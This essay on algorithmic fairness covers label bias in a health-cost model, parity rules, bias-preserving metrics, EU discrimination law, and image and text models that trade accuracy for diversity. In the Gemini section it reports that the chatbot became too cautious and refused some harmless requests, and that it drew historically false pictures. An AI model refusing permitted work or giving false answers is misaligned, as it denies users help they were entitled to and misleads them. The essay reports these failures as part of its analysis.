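Neither of Friedler and colleagues' assumptions fits this case, because the labels were wrong and the groups were also unequal. Black patients cost 12% more than white patients on average ($8,442 against $7,540) but had 58% more chronic conditions (1.90 against 1.20). The difference in the labels was in the right direction but much too small, which no α between 0 and 1 can describe. Demographic parity would have made matters worse by reducing Black patients' share of the places from 17.7% to about 12%, their share of the sample.

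The audit's measure of health is imperfect because it counts only conditions a doctor has diagnosed, and people who have trouble getting care probably have more undiagnosed illness. That error would make Black patients look healthier than they are, so it is more likely to hide the bias than to create it. The laboratory results also support the finding of bias. An auditor can use an imperfect measure of the construct if its errors can't explain the result.

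Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The models differed much less in how well they predicted the various outcomes. Changing the label raised the share of Black patients more than human review did. Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment, and 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random among those with similar scores.

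If costs are the only available label, choosing the inputs carefully can help. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two cost-prediction models on a synthetic version of the same patient data. One used all the available inputs, and the other left out past spending and demographic details. However many places the program had, the smaller model identified more Black patients and more of the patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the next year.

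Researchers have also tried to find bad labels automatically. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method called AEquity on the health cost data and reports that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to choose the least biased label from total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. The method helps only if somebody has already recorded a better label.

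Other methods look for individual labels that seem out of place. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) estimate how strongly each training example affects a model's predictions. They reversed 20% of the labels for one class in a collection of medical images, and the mislabelled images consistently had more influence than the others. Such a method could plausibly find women whom assessors had missed at random. It would have more trouble with assessors who rejected every woman with a career break, because those labels would fit a consistent pattern.

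In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) compare the labels with a model's most confident predictions to estimate how many labels are wrong and in which direction. To correct the resulting disparities, they need to know which group has the cleaner labels. In the hiring example, comparing the groups shows that the labels are inconsistent, but not which group's labels are wrong. A model trained only on the men would select 400 women, and the employer might infer that the assessors had missed 200. But an employer who trusted the women's labels could compare the groups the other way and infer that the assessors had been too generous to men.

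Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the construct for a small part of the population when measuring it for everyone would cost too much. The employer could give a paid trial to 100 men and 100 women chosen at random from those the assessors had rated as unqualified. If the trial is a good test of the job, about 25 of the women and none of the men would turn out to be qualified.

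## When the group difference is real but has unjust causes

Suppose the employer holds the paid trial and finds that the assessors were right. Of the 1,000 men and 1,000 women who applied, 400 men and 200 women can do the job. The gap exists because a local training scheme accepted few women for years. Among both women and men, 60% of those who completed the scheme can do the job, compared with 10% of those who didn't.

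| | Trained | Trained and qualified | Untrained | Untrained and qualified | Total qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 600 | 360 | 400 | 40 | 400 |
| Women | 200 | 120 | 800 | 80 | 200 |

A model that hires exactly these 600 qualified people makes no mistakes. It has zero amplification, satisfies equalized odds, and hires men at twice the rate of women. The labels are correct in this case. If the employer still does something wrong by following them, the wrong is in letting the scheme's discrimination now also determine who gets a job.

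### A rule for enforcing parity

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, seek a general rule for when a developer should enforce demographic parity. They start from Friedler and colleagues' "we're all equal" assumption, which can mean either that groups have equal abilities now or that they would have had equal abilities given equal chances. To separate these meanings, they add an earlier stage, people's potential at birth. Family, schooling and opportunities turn that potential into ability, and the paper calls the group differences that arise in this process "life's bias". Measurement bias occurs later, when someone records that ability incorrectly.

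The argument for treating both kinds of bias alike is that people aren't responsible for either. A woman who loses a job because an assessor underrated her, or because the training scheme turned her away, could not control the reason. Hertweck and colleagues borrow an example from Reuben Binns, in which a bank's records show that women repay loans less often than men. Lenders may have let men pay late without recording it, which would make the records misleading. Or more women than men may be single parents, who really do find it harder to repay. Either way, it seems unfair to hold the record against women.

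Not every difference in people's lives is unjust, however. Parents who read bedtime stories may give their children an advantage, and on some views this is never an injustice, even if the habit is more common in some cultures than in others. Theories of justice draw the line in different places. Luck egalitarians object to any inequality for which people are not responsible. The philosopher John Rawls accepted inequalities that come from natural talent, provided that social class does not influence them and that the worst-off benefit as much as possible. With these qualifications, the rule becomes:

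*A developer should enforce demographic parity if and only if the groups have equal potential at birth and the difference between them comes from mismeasurement or injustice.*

If women and men have equal potential for this job, the rule requires the employer to hire them at the same rate. With 600 jobs, the employer would hire 300 men and 300 women, so 100 unqualified women would get jobs and 100 qualified men would not.

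### Two counterexamples

Hertweck and colleagues build the rule and then reject it, arguing that parity can be wrong even when the difference is unjust and right even when there is no injustice.

For the first direction, they imagine a painful disorder that shortens life. Babies in every group have the same inborn risk, but pollution during pregnancy raises it, and discrimination has left many mothers in the "green" group too poor to move away from chemical factories. A prenatal therapy prevents the disorder but causes recurrent migraines. A test identifies every affected fetus without error.

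Suppose the disorder affects 20 in every 1,000 green pregnancies and 10 in every 1,000 orange ones. If doctors follow the test, they treat 20 in the green group and 10 in the orange group. Treating 10 in each group would achieve parity but leave 10 green children with the disorder. Treating 20 in each would give 10 orange children migraines from a treatment they didn't need. Every child is best off with a correct prediction, so nobody has a complaint against the accurate test, but at least one child would have a complaint against parity.

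This defeats the rule as worded. One obvious objection is that the therapy harms people who do not need it, whereas fairness disputes usually concern things that everyone wants. Hertweck and colleagues reply that many disputed decisions can also harm the people selected. A student can suffer at a university that is too demanding, and a prisoner who reoffends on parole returns with a worse record. But the reply does not apply to ordinary hiring, where most rejected applicants would rather have the job and hiring one person means rejecting another. A defender could restrict the rule to scarce goods that nearly everyone wants, and the prenatal example would no longer count against it.

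Even the restricted rule can give a bad result, as in the health care program that Obermeyer and colleagues audited. Places in the program were scarce and valuable, and the Black patients were sicker. If injustice explains part of that difference in health, the rule calls for parity, which would have given Black patients even fewer places than they got. Past injustice leaves its victims with greater needs and fewer qualifications, so an accurate model helps them when a benefit is given according to need but passes on the disadvantage when it is given according to qualifications. The rule treats both cases alike because it depends only on the cause of the difference.

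The other counterexample concerns drones that rescue people from a flood. Most orange people live in the crowded city and most green people in the suburbs, where each flight finds fewer survivors. Nobody forced them to live apart. A mild preference for neighbours from one's own group is enough to separate two populations over time. A model that maximises lives saved sends nearly all the drones to the city. Hertweck and colleagues think fairness requires parity here, even though no injustice caused the difference, because everyone equally deserves to be rescued.

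They concede that this example is less robust. To see why, suppose that 1,200 people are stranded in each place, there is time for 400 flights, and each flight rescues three people in the city but only one in the suburbs.

| Plan | Flights to city | Flights to suburbs | Rescued in city | Rescued in suburbs | Total rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most lives saved | 400 | 0 | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
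| Equal chances | 100 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 600 |

Equal chances would mean 600 more deaths. Few people would accept that, though many would also refuse to abandon the suburbs completely. Hertweck and colleagues settle for a compromise between the two plans. This shows that fairness has some weight here, but not that it requires parity.

The unfairness is also probably toward people who live in the suburbs, whichever group they belong to, rather than toward one of the groups. Some green people live in the city, so the rescuers could narrow the gap between green and orange by searching those people's streets first, but the suburbs would still get no drones.

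The prenatal example is therefore the stronger of the two. It supports the paper's suggestion that a developer should consider who benefits from the predictions and who is harmed by them, as well as what caused the difference between the groups.

### Grading pupils by their schools' past results

In 2020, the pandemic prevented pupils in England from sitting their A-level exams, whose grades decide university places. The exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set grades instead, partly because it expected teachers' predictions to be too generous. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell describe the result in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, drawing on press reports. The algorithm adjusted pupils' grades to fit their schools' past results. This raised grades at small private schools and lowered them at large state schools, which have taught a larger share of Black, Asian and minority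 ethnic pupils.

The algorithm did what its designers intended. If the baseline is each school's earlier results, there is no amplification at a school whose new grades have the same distribution. But a very good pupil at a school with poor results could not get a grade much above those of earlier pupils. The proportional classifier had the same flaw, because it predicted painting for the right share of women without using any information about what each woman was doing. After a public outcry, officials raised the grades to match teachers' predictions.

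Wachter and colleagues distinguish two problems in this case. The cap on strong pupils was a technical bias, which the officials could correct. The underlying problem was a social bias, because the pupils had never had equal access to good schools, tutoring and support. Much of the anger was about the cap, and someone who sees nothing wrong with matching the data could share that anger, since a pupil who would have earned an A but received a C has been graded incorrectly. An algorithm that gave every pupil exactly the grade they would have earned raises a harder question, because it would have no technical bias but would still reproduce the full effects of unequal schooling.

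### Bias preserving and bias transforming metrics

That algorithm would pass many fairness metrics. Wachter and colleagues call a metric "bias preserving" if a model that reproduces every label exactly is certain to pass it. They chose the name because such a metric can never flag a pattern in the labels as unfair. They call all other metrics "bias transforming".

They applied this test to 20 metrics from a 2018 review. A perfect copy of the labels always passes 11 of them, including equalized odds, equal opportunity, predictive parity and calibration. It passes two more if the model can predict perfectly without using the protected attribute, so 13 metrics are bias preserving. The other seven are bias transforming. They include demographic parity and counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's prediction would be the same had they belonged to another group. Bias amplification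 is not among the 20, but it is also bias preserving because a perfect copy of the labels always scores zero on it.

A model that reproduced the arrest records perfectly would pass both the calibration test that COMPAS's defenders cite and the error-rate test that its critics cite. Wachter and colleagues therefore regard the choice between such metrics as an engineering decision about how to distribute mistakes. Neither metric tests whether a court should accept the pattern of arrests.

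Wachter and colleagues accept "bias preserving" metrics for testing and research, for tasks whose correct answer is known, such as predicting a biopsy result, and for disparities that a court has already found justified. But these metrics can be hard to check in practice. A bank cannot check whether its decisions on new applicants satisfy equalized odds, because it does not learn whether the people it rejected would have repaid unless it lends to some of them at random. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it needs no labels.

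A "bias transforming" metric isn't always a good one, either. The test puts every metric that a perfect copy might fail into this category, so a rule that the employer must hire no women would qualify. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the category is mixed because it is defined negatively. They prefer its better members because using them requires somebody to decide which differences between groups are acceptable.

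Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues (2025), in *Privilege Scores*, adopt the division but complain that bias transforming methods do not define what makes the existing situation unfair. They propose to measure the unfairness by comparing a model's prediction for a person with the prediction for that person in an imagined world where the protected attribute has no effect on the outcome. In their invented example, a bank gives a woman a 30% chance of repaying a mortgage, compared with 97% in the fair world, so her score is −0.67. The method can divide this figure among causes, such as her field of study and whether she has had a leadership job. The bank might then argue that career choices are a legitimate reason to refuse her. The methods they test require a diagram of what causes what, and an employer or bank that draws it wrongly may get a misleading score.

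### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter and colleagues recommend conditional demographic disparity, a metric they introduced in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020). It compares groups only after sorting people by a factor that might justify different treatment, such as salary or length of employment. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues, 2023) defines the ideal result as one where, at each level of the factor, the disadvantaged group makes up the same share of the people rejected as of the people accepted.

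They express departures from this ideal as a ratio, but a difference is easier to follow. The table shows women's share of the people rejected minus their share of the people hired, for the model that hires exactly the 600 qualified applicants.

| Applicants | Hired | Women's share of hired | Rejected | Women's share of rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 600 | 33.3% | 1,400 | 57.1% | 23.8 points |
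| Trained | 480 | 25.0% | 320 | 25.0% | 0 |
| Untrained | 120 | 66.7% | 1,080 | 66.7% | 0 |

The overall disparity in hiring rates between men and women is 23.8 points. It falls to zero among applicants with the same training status, because the model hires 60% of trained applicants and 10% of untrained applicants of either sex.

Now suppose a prejudiced manager rejects 30 of the 120 qualified women who have been through the scheme. Among trained applicants, women then make up 90 of the 450 people hired (20%) and 110 of the 350 rejected (31.4%), a difference of 11.4 points. Trained applicants are 40% of the total, so the weighted average over both levels is 4.6 points, which measures the manager's discrimination separately from the training scheme's.

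Whether the employer should also answer for the scheme depends on whether training is an acceptable condition, and the metric cannot be used to decide that. Wachter and colleagues admit that a developer may pick whichever condition gives a flattering result, and they want companies to publish their conditions so that others can challenge them. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues think that courts or experts should choose the conditions. They had no experts available for their own experiments, so they chose arbitrarily, using prior convictions when predicting reoffending, education when predicting income, and grades when predicting admission to law school. Past injustice could easily have affected all three.

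This blurs the line between bias preserving and bias transforming metrics. Wachter and colleagues point out that equalized odds is itself a form of conditional parity, with the label as the condition. Here, an employer who conditions on training passes a bias transforming test with the same hiring gap of 20 percentage points that equalized odds would allow. But conditional demographic disparity also requires someone to write down "training" as the reason for the gap, and a rejected applicant can dispute that choice.

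### What EU law asks of an employer

Wachter and colleagues also make a legal argument. EU law prohibits direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. It also prohibits indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A minimum height for a job is a standard example, since women are shorter on average. An employer can justify such a rule by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and is necessary and proportionate.

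Lawyers call equal treatment under the same rules formal equality. Substantive equality also takes account of the different positions from which groups start. Wachter and colleagues hold that EU law aims at substantive equality, and they conclude that bias preserving metrics are legally risky for decisions about people. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. A model that copies past decisions accurately will usually reproduce their disparities.
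2. A rejected applicant can therefore point to the known history of inequality as initial evidence of discrimination.
3. The employer must then justify the model, which includes showing that no less discriminatory method would have served the same aim.
4. Bias transforming metrics may count as such a method, so the justification may fail.

They do not say that bias-preserving metrics are illegal, but they advise employers who use these metrics to prepare a justification in advance. They also concede that the law has not established a general duty to dismantle inequality.

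Other legal research gives reasons to doubt that the law's aim is as broad as this argument requires. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* agrees that equalized odds treats the existing situation as acceptable.

But the paper, from 2023, argues that no single metric or threshold can ensure compliance, and that equal treatment is enough in some contexts but not in others. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) cites a ruling that supports this view. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus*, the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer did not have to design its pension scheme around the family responsibilities that kept women from qualifying. The paper adds that differences in education could justify a selection procedure even if past discrimination partly caused those differences. An employer could use the same argument to defend hiring people based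 on their training.

The law is stricter when the difference comes from how the data was measured. Amazon developed a program for sorting CVs that marked applicants down for mentioning, for example, membership of a women's chess team, because the company had mostly hired men for technical jobs. As *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* explains, that record could reflect prejudiced hiring, a shortage of suitable female candidates because others had discouraged women from technical work, or both. Weerts and colleagues argue that copying prejudiced decisions is itself discrimination, so correcting for them needs no special permission. If the gap comes from a shortage of suitable candidates, an employer has more room to justify it but also less freedom to close it.

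### Legal limits on favouring a group

An employer who does want to close the gap may run into the rules on positive action, the EU's term for measures that favour a disadvantaged group. EU law permits such measures but does not generally require them, and Weerts and colleagues show that the Court of Justice has judged quotas strictly:

- In *Kalanke*, an employer chose a woman over an equally qualified man because women were under-represented at that level. The Court ruled this unlawful, since the preference was automatic.
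- In *Marschall*, it accepted a similar policy that allowed an individual man's circumstances to tip the balance in his favour.
- In *Abrahamsson*, it rejected a university policy that allowed a sufficiently qualified woman to be hired over a better-qualified man.

Parity in the training example would go further than the *Abrahamsson* policy, because 100 of the women hired would be unqualified. Weerts and colleagues think a much weaker intervention might be lawful. An employer could treat scores within 0.05 of each other as a tie, break ties in favour of the under-represented group, and have a person review each case with real power to reverse the result. Even then, it is unclear whether a court would accept that scores of 0.90 and 0.92 mean equal qualifications.

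Equalized odds is a bias preserving metric, but it can face the same obstacle. As with COMPAS, an imperfect model usually has unequal error rates when base rates differ. If fewer women than men are qualified, the employer would have to set a lower threshold for women to equalise the error rates, and a woman and a man with the same score could then get different decisions. Weerts and colleagues call the result a hidden quota. Such unequal treatment is a serious difficulty for the division, which associates bias preserving metrics with formal equality.

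In the United States, the counterpart of indirect discrimination is disparate impact. Under a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978, a hiring process is suspect if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of another's. In the training example, women's rate is half of men's. Hertweck and colleagues note that companies selling hiring algorithms often treat this rule of thumb as a fixed requirement. American law has since become less favourable to group-based remedies. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard's race-based admissions, and in April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority.

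### When parity does not help

The employer could also reach parity by hiring only 200 people from each group. This would deny jobs to 200 qualified men without giving one to any additional woman. Some fairness algorithms equalise groups this way, which philosophers call levelling down. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* points out that levelling down conflicts with EU case law. In *Cresco*, a dispute about religious holidays, the Court of Justice held that an employer could not restore equality by withdrawing a benefit from the workers who had it, and had to extend it to the others.

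Extending a benefit can do harm too, if the people who receive it are not in a position to use it. Wachter and colleagues warn that a bank enforcing parity may lend to people whose low salaries, themselves a result of past injustice, prevent them from repaying. Liu and colleagues analysed this kind of delayed harm in 2018. As an illustration, suppose that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. For someone who repays with probability p, the expected change is

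50p − 100(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is above two-thirds. A borrower with an even chance of repaying loses 25 points on average, and will find the next loan harder to get. But a cautious bank might refuse everyone whose chance is below 90%. If it reached parity by lending to people with an 80% chance, their scores would rise by 20 points on average. Parity can therefore help or harm the same group, depending on how cautious the bank was before and how far it has to lower its threshold.

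A model can only change who gets the existing jobs or loans, given people as they are now. Wachter and colleagues describe technical fixes as temporary treatments for the symptoms of inequality. If the training scheme had accepted 600 women, as it did men, 360 of them would be qualified, along with 40 of the untrained women. The accurate model would then hire 40% of each group, with no fairness constraint and no mistakes. The Court of Justice has also been more lenient towards outreach and training programs than towards hiring quotas. Opening the scheme to women now would not help those who have already applied, unless the employer offered to train some of them itself.

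## When departing from the data produces falsehoods

In hiring, departing from accurate labels can give people jobs they can't do. In a picture or a written answer, it can give the user false information. The best-known case is Google's Gemini chatbot, which began generating pictures of people at the start of February 2024. *FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) recounts that users soon found it drew Black Vikings and Asian Nazis without being asked to. About three weeks after the launch, Google announced that it had paused the feature.

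In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, or a person walking a dog, probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model had become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

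An invented dog walker could be of any ethnicity, so showing a range of people is one of several reasonable targets. History limits who could have been a Viking or a Nazi soldier, so a picture of one can be wrong, just as a caption can be wrong about whether somebody is painting. Gemini applied the same rule, to show a range of people, to both kinds of prompt. Google could have prevented the false pictures by dropping the rule, but then prompts that left ethnicity open would have returned whatever mix of people the model had learned from its training pictures.

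Raghavan also mentions prompts that name a group, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog". Here the model only has to follow the user's specification.

### 756 historical prompts

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured the same error in two other image generators, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0. Its benchmark has 756 entries, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each names a historical event and a role in it, and records which groups were most common in that role and which took part at all. GPT-4o proposed the events and filled in the groups from Wikipedia. Two people checked 130 entries and found about 93% of these answers correct.

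The researchers asked for a picture of the people in each role, with and without an instruction to make them diverse. A program called FairFace then sorted the faces into two genders and seven racial categories.

Suppose everyone in a role was white, and the picture shows mostly white people with a few Black and East Asian people. The picture correctly shows white people as the most common group, but it includes two extra groups. It is therefore right about the presence or absence of five of the seven groups, a presence score of 71%. The table shows DALL-E 3's results for race, averaged over two wordings of the diversity instruction.

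| Prompt | Most common group | Groups present | Extra groups per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 77.4% | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Diversity instruction | 72.2% | 56.5% | 2.1 |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 78.5% | 63.9% | 1.6 |
| The same, with facts from a language model's memory | 78.6% | 63.5% | 1.7 |
| The same, with facts from Wikipedia | 79.6% | 69.0% | 1.0 |

The diversity instruction lowered the presence score by about eight points. Stable Diffusion's score fell by three to five points. The gender results are less reliable, because one row of DALL-E 3's figures is identical to a row of Stable Diffusion's, probably because of a copying error.

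DALL-E 3 was often wrong even without the instruction, and the first column overstates its accuracy. If one group was the most common and the picture shows another, the picture still scores 71% because it is right about the other five groups, which were not the most common. An average of 72% is therefore very poor.

FairFace may have caused some of these errors. When Huang and colleagues checked it on 100 generated pictures, it got race wrong about 20% of the time and gender about 2%. If a picture shows a crowd of white people, misclassifying one face is enough to count a group that isn't there. The differences between the rows are more trustworthy than the scores themselves, since the same program classified every picture.

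The instruction increased racial diversity in the pictures in 55% of cases. Accuracy fell in 64% of those cases and held steady or improved in the rest, as can happen when a model has left out people who took part.

The most effective remedy starts with a Wikipedia search for who took part in the event. A language model turns the results into instructions for the picture, which go into the prompt alongside the request for diversity. With this addition, DALL-E 3 was more accurate than with no diversity instruction. Asking a language model to reason step by step helped less. In some cases, the model recognized that only men had been involved and then planned how to change that in the picture.

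The Wikipedia method has an advantage in this test, however. Wan and colleagues used the same search procedure to write the answer key, so where Wikipedia or the search was misleading, the method and the key may both contain the same mistake.

### Nineteen statistics, asked two ways

Huang and colleagues tested whether models treat factual and open questions differently. They collected 19 US statistics, including unemployment, crime and life expectancy, with figures by gender, race or both. For the factual queries, they asked language models which group has the highest or lowest rate. For the open queries, they described situations, such as a supermarket guard who must judge which of four people is least likely to have been shoplifting, knowing only their names, ages, genders and races. The researchers want the model to choose at random here, because a group's crime rate doesn't reveal what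 one member did.

They also prove that a model can't give accurate and evenly spread answers to the same question. They measure evenness by entropy, scaled so that it is 1 when a model gives every option equally often and 0 when it always gives the same one. The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose a question has k options, and the model gives the correct one a share a of the time.
2. The remaining share, 1 − a, is most even when the k − 1 wrong options split it equally.
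3. Evenness can therefore be at most [−a log a − (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(k − 1))] / log k.

With two options, a model that is right 90% of the time can have an evenness of at most 47%, and a model that is always right has an evenness of zero.

This limit applies to each question separately, so the proof does not rule out a model that is accurate on factual questions and even-handed on open ones. The table shows how close two models came to doing both. For open questions, "agreement" is how often the model chose the group that the statistic suggests, so the ideal is 50% for gender and 25% for race.

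| Model | Factual: accuracy | Factual: evenness | Open: agreement | Open: evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, gender | 95.6% | 3.1% | 54.4% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4o, race | 54.6% | 3.5% | 29.7% | 94.3% |
| DALL-E 3, gender | 58.4% | 82.2% | 55.8% | 87.3% |
| DALL-E 3, race | 30.3% | 79.2% | 27.8% | 74.8% |

On gender, GPT-4o did nearly everything the researchers wanted. On race, it got almost half of the factual questions wrong. The evenness of its answers was close to zero, meaning it repeated the same wrong answers, so a concern for equal shares can't explain the errors. The model either lacked the correct statistics or misinterpreted them. DALL-E 3 behaved almost identically on both kinds of query, which was also Gemini's failing.

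The factual test is less suitable for image generators, though. Huang and colleagues asked them for a portrait of a person "representing" the highest rate of unemployment, for example, and counted only the group with that rate as correct. Suppose one group has 100 people, 20% of them unemployed, and another has 900 people, 10% of them unemployed. The smaller group has the higher rate, but 90 of the 110 unemployed people belong to the larger one. A model that drew a realistic sample of the unemployed would be wrong 82% of the time by this measure.

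Language models were less even-handed when the open query began by stating which groups had the highest and lowest rates. GPT-4o's agreement with the statistic rose from 30% to 47% for race. Huang and colleagues count this as a bias. Someone who thinks it rational to use a base rate when there is no other evidence would disagree, but a guard with no other evidence should not be picking suspects at all, even at random.

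### When a model should treat groups differently

A model can also err by failing to recognise a difference between groups. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of Claude answering that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women, and Gemini suggesting Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China.

They divide fairness benchmarks into three types:

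- A descriptive benchmark asks about the world as it is. One question asks whether Black or white people were overrepresented among social and human service assistants in 2020.
- A normative benchmark asks what should happen, and its answers depend on values. One question asks whether a Lakota tribal member or a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.
- A correlation benchmark leaves open which of these it is testing. An example is comparing how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as".

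Bias amplification metrics belong to the correlation type when researchers apply them to open prompts, which set no target. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that more than half were of this type. In 32 of the 37, a model could get a perfect score by ignoring group differences.

One fairness test has eight scenarios with 2,000 questions each. The four descriptive scenarios cover religion, occupations, discrimination law and asylum. The four normative ones cover harmful assumptions, harmful phrases, affirmative action and cultural appropriation. The right answer distinguishes between groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the rest. For example, a shop that bans headwear may forbid a job applicant to wear a baseball cap, but US law generally requires it to accommodate a hijab.

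Each model gets two scores. "Difference awareness" is the share of questions that call for a distinction that the model gets right. "Contextual awareness" falls when the model also picks a group in questions that don't call for a distinction. Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and wrongly picks a group in 300 of the 1,000 that don't. Its difference awareness is 60%, and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 300), or 67%. A model that answers every question with "no difference" has a difference awareness of zero.

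Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored nearly perfectly on two popular fairness benchmarks but seldom above 75% on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness, so the researchers doubt that improving general ability will solve the problem.

Wang and colleagues then gave three of the larger models instructions that other researchers had designed to reduce bias, such as a warning that it is illegal to consider any protected characteristic. Difference awareness got worse in nearly every case. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that neither women nor men were. The asylum questions were an exception. Wang's team suspects that the instructions made models more likely to choose a group that could claim asylum instead of denying it to both.

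The debiasing instruction did much more damage on the normative questions, but that damage is also more debatable. One question asks whether more effort should go into recruiting Black or white management analysts, and the expected answer is Black. Someone who opposes affirmative action would say that the instruction had corrected the model. Wang and colleagues accept that people will dispute such values, and advise against averaging the eight scores. The errors on descriptive questions are harder to excuse, because the instruction replaced true answers with false ones.

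Instructions to pay more attention to differences had the reverse effect, raising difference awareness and lowering contextual awareness. None of the instructions specified when a difference mattered. This is the same problem Gemini had, but in text, and making one general rule stronger or weaker doesn't solve it.

### A prompt that is partly factual

So far, accuracy and equal shares have conflicted because the question wasn't specified. Someone who asks which group lives longest needs an accurate answer, not an even spread of answers, while a picture of an invented dog walker has no facts to get wrong. But many prompts mix fact and invention, such as "Twenty doctors at an American hospital in 1950," which describes invented people in a real time and place.

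Suppose one in twenty American doctors in 1950 was a woman. We can apply Wan and colleagues' two measures, the most common group and the groups present, to four possible pictures.

| Women in the picture | Men in the picture | Most common gender | Genders present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 19 | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 11 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 5 | 0% | 100% |

The picture with nine women gets the same perfect scores as the picture with one, which matches the profession. The all-male picture loses marks for leaving out women, although about 36% of random groups of twenty doctors would have had no women (0.95²⁰). Each of the fifteen women in the last picture could have been a doctor in 1950, so the picture is misleading only as a whole, and only to someone who takes it as typical.

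Each woman added beyond the first makes women doctors more visible but the picture less representative of the profession. The facts rule out some pictures, such as one where most doctors are women when the user asked for a typical hospital, but they still leave a range to choose from. The choice depends on the picture's purpose, which the user could state, as with pictures of nurses for a teacher or a novelist.

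Without that detail, the model has to guess what the picture is for, but it could also offer a choice. Wang and colleagues point to Google Translate, which translates the gender-neutral Turkish phrase "o bir doktor" as both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor". An image generator could similarly offer two labelled versions, one that follows the historical record and one that does not. A user who asks for the Founding Fathers as Black women has already made that choice, so drawing them that way deceives nobody.

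### Executive Order 14319 and the budget office memo

The Gemini pictures also influenced American policy. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Its first example is a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles":

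- Truth-seeking: models must be truthful when a user wants factual information or analysis, give priority to historical accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- Ideological neutrality: models must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

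Contracts must make a vendor pay for removing a model if an agency cancels because the vendor broke these terms and didn't fix the problem.

That December, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agency spending, issued the detailed rules in a memo by its director, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04; Vought, 2025). Agencies must request at least four things from a vendor: its acceptable use policy, a summary of how it built and tested the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad output. They may also request other information, such as the standing instructions the developer gives the model and the results of its bias tests. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. It expires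 after two years unless the office extends it.

A false picture of the Founding Fathers clearly violates the truth-seeking principle. But the order defines language models as models that produce text, so it doesn't directly cover image generators. The memo asks agencies to apply its documentation rules to image generators only "where practicable".

Neither document sets a target for prompts with no factual answer. The order lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as a form of DEI, but doesn't name a baseline for measuring it. An official might call it manipulation if a developer adjusts a model so that half the engineers it depicts are women, but adjusting the model to match labour statistics is manipulation too. Because the neutrality principle forbids only intentional judgments, a developer's safest course may be never to examine the gender mix, even if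 the model exaggerates the real imbalance.

Disclosure might let a developer depart from the data and still comply, because the order tells the budget office to let vendors meet the neutrality principle by publishing their standing instructions or similar documents. A developer who openly states that its pictures show groups in equal shares could argue that users can readily see the judgment behind them. The memo lets agencies ask how a model responds when information is "subject to individual interpretation", but does not specify how it should respond.

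### Reactions, and the rules in 2026

Supporters of the policy in the administration argue that the government should not pay for models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model are "pretty harsh". Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, also approves of the principles but doubts that anyone will enforce them. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026), she objects that vendors evaluate their own models and that agencies need to revise existing contracts only where practicable. A coalition that includes her group complained that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, had produced claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and Holocaust deniers' talking points,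 but the administration continued to expand its use of the model.

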